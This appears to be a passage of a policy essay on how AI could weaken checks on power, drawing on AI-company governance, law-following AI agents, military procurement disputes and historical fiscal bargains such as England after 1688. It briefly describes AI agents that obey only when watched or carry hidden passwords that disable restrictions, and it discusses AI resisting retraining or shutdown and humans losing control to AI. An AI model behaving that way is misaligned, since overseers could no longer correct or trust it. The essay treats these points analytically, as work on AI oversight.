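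AI companies have worried about the first kind for years. In 2017, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman more recently told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need.

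In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for its AI model, Claude, in which it tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall admires the thinking but says the document isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure to make his successors respect them.

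Hall prefers the example of England after 1688. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, so breaking its bargain with Parliament would have cost it money. Nobody has comparable power to make Anthropic follow its constitution. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes that document as a tool for training a model, not a source of legal liability.

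The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, defends Anthropic's freedom to rewrite the constitution because it is at best a second draft on some very hard questions and will need to change as circumstances change. This is a good reason to keep the text easy to amend, but it doesn't follow that one company should be able to amend it alone. Anthropic could still revise the document if an outside body had the right to see each change in advance and delay it.

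Hall similarly proposes, as a first step, an outside board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to Anthropic's safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days, either by its own vote or after an employee petition. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic have no such power.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI had already tried a board with real legal power. A non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

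Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

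The directors had the legal means to act, but almost nobody else had a motive to support them. Employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal at risk. The directors also explained themselves badly, and many employees seem to have thought the decision was wrong. An outside board like Hall's could lose in the same way. His proposal to let employees start a review would help, because the board would then have some of the staff on its side from the beginning.

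The case also complicates the argument about human cooperation, because employees' power to walk out protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him. If AI systems did most of a company's research, a threat by staff to leave would matter less. That would make it easier for a board to dismiss a chief executive, but it would also help a chief executive ignore employees who objected to a dangerous model. The second effect seems more worrying, since chief executives run companies every day and boards rarely intervene.

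### One person's decision

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a US president with sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and cites polls showing that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. Even a president with that authority needs officers to carry out the order. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that he would have refused an illegal order, but that he didn't know exactly what would have happened next.

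Sole authority over nuclear weapons has a military reason, because a president might have only minutes to decide before incoming missiles destroyed American ones. A company about to release a model faces competition but no such deadline, so there is usually time for a second person to examine the decision first. The case for shared authority is therefore stronger for AI companies than for nuclear launch, even though a nuclear war would do far more immediate damage.

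### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials, it might also take over their role of refusing unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law. An agent here is an AI system that can do computer tasks as well as a human expert.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) focuses on government and contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which would break any law to serve their boss. A soldier ordered to murder a politician may refuse for fear of prison, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. The threat of prison is already weaker than it looks in the United States, because presidents can pardon federal crimes.

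Laws bind only persons, so at present an AI agent can't break them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose giving agents legal duties without rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests Spanish law as a possible model, since it already recognises some entities without legal personality. If agents had such duties, Congress could refuse to fund government agents for policing, prosecution or surveillance until they had passed a test of whether they obey the law. The test would have to detect agents that obey only while someone is watching, and hidden passwords that switch the restrictions off.

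Even a reliable agent would need to know what the law required. Colonel Cho had to decide within minutes whether his orders were legal, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the president's actions. An agent that refused every doubtful order would be useless in a real emergency, but one that accepted the president's interpretation would have obeyed Yoon. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a law-following requirement would intrude on an American president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. This may be the most important question about their proposal, because a president who plans to break the law can usually find a lawyer who will say the plan is legal.

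Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgment. Its constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to support checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them. Relying on Claude's judgment would help if a government changed the law to entrench itself, but it gives a private company a large say in what counts as legitimate. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer to rely on the law, partly because elected legislatures write it and courts interpret it.

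Claude may refuse an instruction, but it must not resist when Anthropic tries to retrain it or shut it down, because an AI with bad values could do great harm if nobody could correct it. But in Madison's terms, Claude is like a judge whom the government can dismiss after any verdict. If Claude refuses an order from Anthropic's leaders, they can train a version that complies. The employees who do the training could still object or leak, so the check would again depend on humans.

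### When the supplier refuses

A government can also replace a company whose AI refuses. Anthropic's contracts with the US military barred using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. Within days, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days.

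Anthropic sued in March. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one of the government's two designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials said private companies cannot dictate how the government uses technology in war. This is a reasonable position in a democracy, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit when the government is the first to decide what is lawful. Anthropic's refusal worked more like the resignations of 1973 than like Kwak's inaction in Seoul. It drew public attention, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from someone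 else or run a model that anyone can download.

### Better tools for courts and legislatures

Another remedy is to give Congress and the courts their own AI. A congressional committee could use it to search thousands of contracts for signs of illegal surveillance, and a judge could use it to test the government's claims about how a system works. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI and more technical staff for Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

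He has doubts about his own suggestions. A president can classify the information that overseers need, and legislators who understand a problem may still support a president from their own party. A president can also easily remove inspectors general inside the executive branch. President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025.

Tools would also do little to help Congress oversee fast operations. No committee could approve or reject a cyber operation that lasts three minutes. Congress would have to limit such operations in advance, require the software to keep records that officials can't alter, and examine those records afterwards. Rozenshtein also mentions ending emergency powers after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. The president could veto any of these laws, so Congress would probably have to pass them before a president had much to lose from them.

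### Rules that enforce themselves

Engineers could build some limits into government systems so that enforcing them doesn't depend on an AI's judgment or an official's courage. A surveillance database might open a person's file only with a judge's digital signature, and an armed drone might need codes from two separate military commands.

Whether a two-key rule works depends on who holds the keys and who can update the software. If the president appoints both commanders, requiring a second signature doesn't add an independent judgment. The rule also wouldn't cover a copy of the surveillance data on another computer.

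Rigid rules can also protect an abuse of power. If South Korea's military systems had been built to obey any order with a valid presidential signature, nobody could have held the troops back. The more reliably a system enforces its rules, the more it matters who wrote them and how legislators can change them.

| Repair | Who would control it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The developer, under a standard set by the legislature | The developer, by retraining it; the government, by changing supplier |
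| AI tools for courts and legislatures | Courts and legislatures, if they choose and pay for the tools | The executive, by withholding information; the supplier, by altering the model |
| Rules built into systems | Whoever holds the keys | Whoever updates the software or appoints the key holders |
| AI from several suppliers | Procurement officials, under rules set by the legislature | A government that excludes the suppliers it dislikes |

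### Why several checks can fail at once

Having many checks is useful mainly if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a court, a legislature and an auditor each miss 30% of abuses. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7% of abuses will get past all three. If their mistakes all come from relying on the same expert, 30% will get past all three.

Rost (2026) argues that checks on a far more capable authority tend to fail together in this way in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, such as monitoring a treaty, and assumes it at least tries to do its job. People can shut it down and must periodically renew its authority. Rost judges this arrangement by six requirements drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

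Normally, one check on an authority can be weak while the others still work. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, for example, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. With a superintelligent authority, legislators could not follow its reasons, judge its answers or tell whether it deserved to be replaced. Legitimacy, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions would all weaken together, because each needs overseers who can evaluate what the authority is doing.

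Rost finds lasting problems with four of the six requirements. Better institutions might solve two of them: the tendency of the system's role to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two may need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it means to justify a decision to people who can't understand the reasons, or for people to contest a decision made by a system that will always be more capable than they are.

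This is a conceptual argument, not a study of real governments, and much of the conclusion follows from assuming such a large gap in ability. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six requirements, so the requirements don't rule out every institution. A milder form of the argument applies to a human president whose AI is much better than anything available to Congress or the courts. All the overseers would then have the same disadvantage, however many there were.

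Rost suggests that several AI systems checking one another might do better than one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and to have auditors look for secret loyalties. If Congress used a different company's model from the president's, a hidden loyalty in one would not automatically compromise the other. But companies train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so the models may share blind spots. Auditors would need to test whether the models make different mistakes before anyone counted them as separate checks.

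## Taxes, labour and military service as sources of citizens' power

Courts and legislatures can restrain a government most easily when they control something it needs. In seventeenth-century England, kings needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, and for much of the century they tried to rule without Parliament. They lost this contest in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when James II fled and Parliament gave the throne to William III and Mary II.

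### A king who needed money

The Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders got it back only in 1628. Kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them, so lenders could not count on the courts.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the settlement after 1688 made the Crown's promises believable by making them hard to break. The king needed Parliament's consent to tax and borrow, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the wealthy, who had little reason to let him default. In return for these limits, Parliament voted William III enough tax to fight France. A king who broke the bargain would lose his income and might lose his throne, as two of William's predecessors had in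 the previous forty years.

Lenders responded by lending far more. Debt rose from 2–3% of national output in 1688 to about 40% in 1697.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1 million | 6–30%, on small short-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Later historians have questioned how much of this the constitution explains. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, and that Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well. Stasavage compares England with France and finds that the credibility of English debt depended on which party controlled Parliament. In *1688 and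 all that*, Hodgson (2016) points out that property in England had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century, at least for the rich. He thinks the wars that followed the revolution did more to create the new system of taxes and borrowing.

The role of war fits the bargaining argument quite well, because a king fighting an expensive war needs Parliament more. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends 1688 as a turning point on somewhat different grounds from North and Weingast. Earlier kings had received the customs taxes for life. Parliament gave them to William for six months, then another six, then one year, four years and five. Cox measures the strength of this leash as

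*T* / [(1 + *r*)ⁿ × (*P* + *T*)]

where *T* is the yearly income that Parliament could end, *P* is the king's permanent income, *n* is the number of years before Parliament could act, and *r* is the rate at which the king discounts the future. The result is 7% for James II and 69% for William. Cox also answers the point about interest rates. Nervous lenders mostly lend less, or for shorter periods, instead of charging more, so the amount of debt is better evidence. England had no long-term debt backed by taxes until 1693, and £29.6 million of it by 1715.

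Cox's formula also shows how a new source of income could make a ruler less dependent on Parliament. Suppose William had owned a mine that Parliament could not touch and that brought in three times as much as all his other income. The share of his income that Parliament controlled would have fallen from 69% to 17%. A government that owned profitable data centres needing few workers would have a similar source of income.

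The English case is less comforting for ordinary citizens for two reasons. First, North and Weingast think the Crown would probably have won against Parliament if it had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. Parliament's control of money therefore worked partly because the king lacked soldiers. Second, the bargain protected only people who had what the king needed. Before 1832, at most 3% of the English could vote. A government that needs chips and investment might make a similar bargain with AI companies and leave everyone else out.

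### Why elites shared the vote

The vote spread to poorer people in the nineteenth century, although the rich could expect them to vote for higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote to prevent revolution. Payments alone might not have kept people calm, because people can organise a revolt only at certain times and know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more credible promise because it gives them a lasting say over taxes that the elite can't easily take away.

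Suppose, using invented numbers, that each poor person earns 20 a year. Taxes on the rich could raise this to 35. A revolution would raise it only to 30, because it would destroy some of the country's wealth. The poor can organise a revolt in one year out of ten. If the elite keeps power and redistributes only in those years, each poor person averages 21.5 a year, less than the 30 from revolting. If the poor get the vote, they can have 35 every year and have no reason to revolt.

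Better-organised people may be less likely to get the vote. If they could threaten a revolt in eight years out of ten, payments alone would bring them an average of 32, more than they would get from a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state while a small elite kept control. They have since corrected the formal result behind this part of the argument, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

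There is good evidence that fear of revolution contributed to Britain's 1832 reform. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots by farm labourers in 1830 and 1831 and counted those within 10 km of each English constituency. Support for pro-reform candidates rose more in constituencies with more riots nearby. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains on the most cautious estimate. They did not predict the results of the previous election, which was held before most of the riots, so it is less likely that reform-minded areas simply rioted more.

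However, the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The 1832 reform raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a reform works as a promise only if it gives the poor a majority, so the model fits the reforms of 1867 and 1884 better than that of 1832. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* raises another problem: governments lacked the means to collect redistributive taxes before the vote widened. Rulers may have avoided creating those means because they feared who would use them.

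### What changes when machines can do the work

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds if people attempt one, and that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Both assumptions become much harder to defend if machines can police and fight.

| What the bargain depends on | How AI could change it | Effect on citizens' power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Loyal machines replace soldiers and police | Weaker |
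| What people earn without revolting | AI takes their jobs | They have less to lose |
| What a successful revolt would capture | Owners lock their models or move them abroad | Weaker |
| How often people can organise | AI helps organisers, and helps police find them | Unclear |
| How much tax a majority could collect | AI companies move their work to other countries | The vote is worth less |
| How hard it is to withdraw the vote | A ruler needs fewer people to enforce the decision | Weaker |

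The first two rows have opposite effects. Suppose a failed revolt would leave people in the example with 10 a year. While they earn 20, revolt is worth trying only if the chance of success is at least 50%. If AI cuts their earnings to 12, a 10% chance is enough. The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. If office workers lose their jobs while human soldiers still guard the government, people will have both a stronger reason to revolt and some chance of winning. If machines take over policing first, rulers could ignore even desperate people.

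Military service also gave citizens leverage. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, and let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted its men for most of the nineteenth century and still gave rich taxpayers far more weight in its elections.

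Workers gain power when they can refuse to work, and soldiers when they can refuse to fire. A ruler's need for people has never been enough to make the ruler treat them well. Slave owners, for example, depended on the work of people who had no rights. AI would weaken people who already have the power to refuse, but many people have never had much of it.

### Governments that live on oil

The closest evidence on governments that don't need their citizens' taxes comes from oil states. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. He also suggested that oil brought growth without moving many people into the kinds of jobs that had helped citizens organise elsewhere.

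In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) reached the opposite conclusion. They used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past, so that lasting differences between countries, such as geography, could not produce the result. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that at most eight might have suffered politically from them.

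In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. They also point out that a small move towards democracy in oil states proves little if other countries moved much further.

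They explain the break around 1980 by a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and their revenues grew greatly. This seems the most convincing reading of the evidence, though the timing alone can't prove it. For AI, it suggests watching who receives the profits. A government that nationalised its AI companies might come to resemble an oil state after 1980. A government that left them in private hands but drew most of its taxes from them would depend on the companies instead of its citizens.

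The comparison with oil states could either overstate or understate the effect of AI. These studies test whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether established democracies collapse. But governments with oil revenue still depend on workers and soldiers, whereas a government with sufficiently capable AI might not. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers stopped the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which brought down the Shah's government.

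Norway is the usual exception. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, lists Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, gave all men the vote in 1898 and all women in 1913, and found its first big oil field only in 1969. By then it had strong parties, independent courts and a working tax system. It now saves much of its oil income in a public fund, and parliament decides how much to spend each year.

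Norway's experience is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives, because it shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway also kept ordinary taxes high and most of its people in work, so its government continued to need them. It would be much harder for institutions to survive the loss of citizens' economic value.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

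Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil argument to AI. Governments and companies now spend money on schools and health partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. If AI produced most of the income, the powerful would lose much of this incentive. *The Intelligence Curse* describes companies first ceasing to hire junior staff, then laying off more senior people, until ordinary workers have few ways to rise. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that losing the incentive to care about people does not guarantee neglect.

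*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well partly because all three needed human work and judgment. A company might replace its staff with AI to keep up with a competitor, and a ministry might use AI to clear a backlog. Each decision could be sensible, yet people could lose influence over all three at once, even if no ruler is selfish and no AI system seizes power. Companies with more AI income could lobby for weaker rules, for example, and AI-written news could make those rules seem reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future.

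Pensioners complicate both arguments. They do little paid work and generally pay less tax than people with jobs, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. This may be because pensioners vote, and because younger workers have parents and expect to grow old. A defender of the intelligence curse can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, and that somebody has to pay for the pensions. Both answers are plausible, but there has been no modern country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position.

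*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' account, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is worth questioning, because people who were losing their jobs could strike, sabotage data centres or elect politicians who promised to stop the technology. Such resistance would be most effective early, while companies still needed many workers. It would be less likely if people became richer as they became less necessary, because they might not notice they were losing power.

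### Would votes and property be enough?

The right to vote may not protect citizens whose taxes, labour and military service are no longer needed, because governments can take it away. While they kept it, they could vote themselves a generous share of AI-generated wealth. But France, which gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848, removed it from 2.8 million of them in 1850 and lost its republic to a coup in 1851. In England in the 1680s, the Crown rewrote town charters to keep opponents out of Parliament, and only one of the 104 members elected under the new charters belonged to the opposition. James II then turned on his own supporters, and they helped remove him. A ruler who relied on machines that reliably obeyed would depend on fewer supporters who could do the same.

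A second reply is that people own homes, shares and pensions, so they would receive some of the income from AI. This would help many people, but the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the shares held by households. Owning property also doesn't ensure that people can defend it. Property owners had power in 1688 because the Crown needed to tax them and borrow from them.

AI might help citizens organise. In 1830, riots spread along the roads as labourers saw or heard that others nearby had joined. An AI assistant could find people with the same complaint across a whole country and help them agree on demands, though police could use similar tools to find the leaders. However well organised they are, people have limited power if they have nothing to withhold, and a general strike does little harm to an economy that no longer depends on the strikers' labour. They could still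 block roads or refuse to buy things, but a government with its own AI income would worry less about lost sales. The German example suggests that well-organised people might win payments without winning power.

The best reply is probably that institutions can outlive their causes. Judges and officials follow rules partly because they expect everyone else to, and a politician who breaks them first takes a personal risk. These habits could last for decades after the original bargain disappeared. North and Weingast give a reason to doubt they would last indefinitely. Medieval kings generally tried to honour their debts, but some stopped when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. Hatred of Jews was widespread long before that, so it can't fully explain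 the timing.

A slow decline would at least leave time to repair the institutions. A democracy whose courts and elections kept working for another twenty years could use them to write a new bargain, if people recognised in time why they needed one.

### Giving people capital or compute

Several proposals would replace people's wages with a share of AI. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the shares and the money from a land tax to every adult citizen. If nobody sold their shares, citizens would own about 22% of each company after ten years. In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of computing power that they could use, sell or donate. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and favour tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them.

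A share of AI could keep people comfortable without giving them much power. If the world had 40 million chips as powerful as an H100 and divided them equally, each person would get about seven minutes of one chip a day. That would be useful for answering questions, but it would give people leverage only if they could withhold it together. Many might also sell their share. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed.

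Governments can also take such gifts back. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Individual accounts aren't necessarily safer. In 2008 Argentina's government took over roughly $30 billion in private pension savings with the approval of its Congress, and promised the owners state pensions instead.

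| What people receive | How a government could take it back | What might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly payment | Leave it out of the budget | Voters, or a constitutional right to the money |
| Shares in AI companies | Tax, dilute or nationalise them | Courts, and powerful owners of the same shares |
| Computing time on company servers | Order the company to cut people off | Suppliers in several countries |
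| Chips that people keep themselves | Ban or confiscate them | The difficulty of finding many small machines |

Shares look safer than cash, because a government could not easily single out ordinary owners if they held the same shares as rich investors. Parliament gave lenders similar protection after 1688. Chips kept at home would be hard for a government to confiscate, but also hard for arms inspectors to find. The proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence would put larger groups of chips in monitored facilities, where a government could seize them much more easily.

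All these protections depend on somebody being able to resist the government. One way to preserve that ability is to keep the government and its citizens dependent on each other. A law could require human officers in the police, the army and the tax service even after machines could do the work more cheaply, which would preserve some of people's power to refuse orders. The requirement would become expensive, and a government facing a rival with a fully automated army would be under pressure to drop it. War made the king need people's money more in William's day, but a war between countries with advanced AI might make governments rely on people less.

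Citizens could instead control something the government needs, such as computing power. A public fund could own the data centres that run government services and lease them to the government for a year at a time. An elected assembly would have to renew each lease, much as Parliament renewed William's taxes, and the chips could be designed to stop working without the assembly's digital signature. Engineers would have to make this lock hard to remove, including by the AI systems running on the chips. The government might still build secret data centres or send troops to seize the public ones.

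An assembly's threat to switch off all the state's computing power would often not be believable, because carrying it out would be too dangerous. Hospitals and air defences might stop too. Cox describes the same difficulty with cutting off a king's money while his army was in the field. Parliament gradually found a smaller punishment, threatening the king's income to force out a minister whose advice it disliked. An assembly that controlled computing power would need similar ways to punish a minister without shutting down the state.

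Citizens would probably have to win such an arrangement while the government still needed them. William resisted giving Parliament a say over new long-term debt until 1693, when he urgently needed money for the war and part of his customs income was about to expire. A government with its own AI income and a loyal automated army would not be under that kind of pressure to concede.
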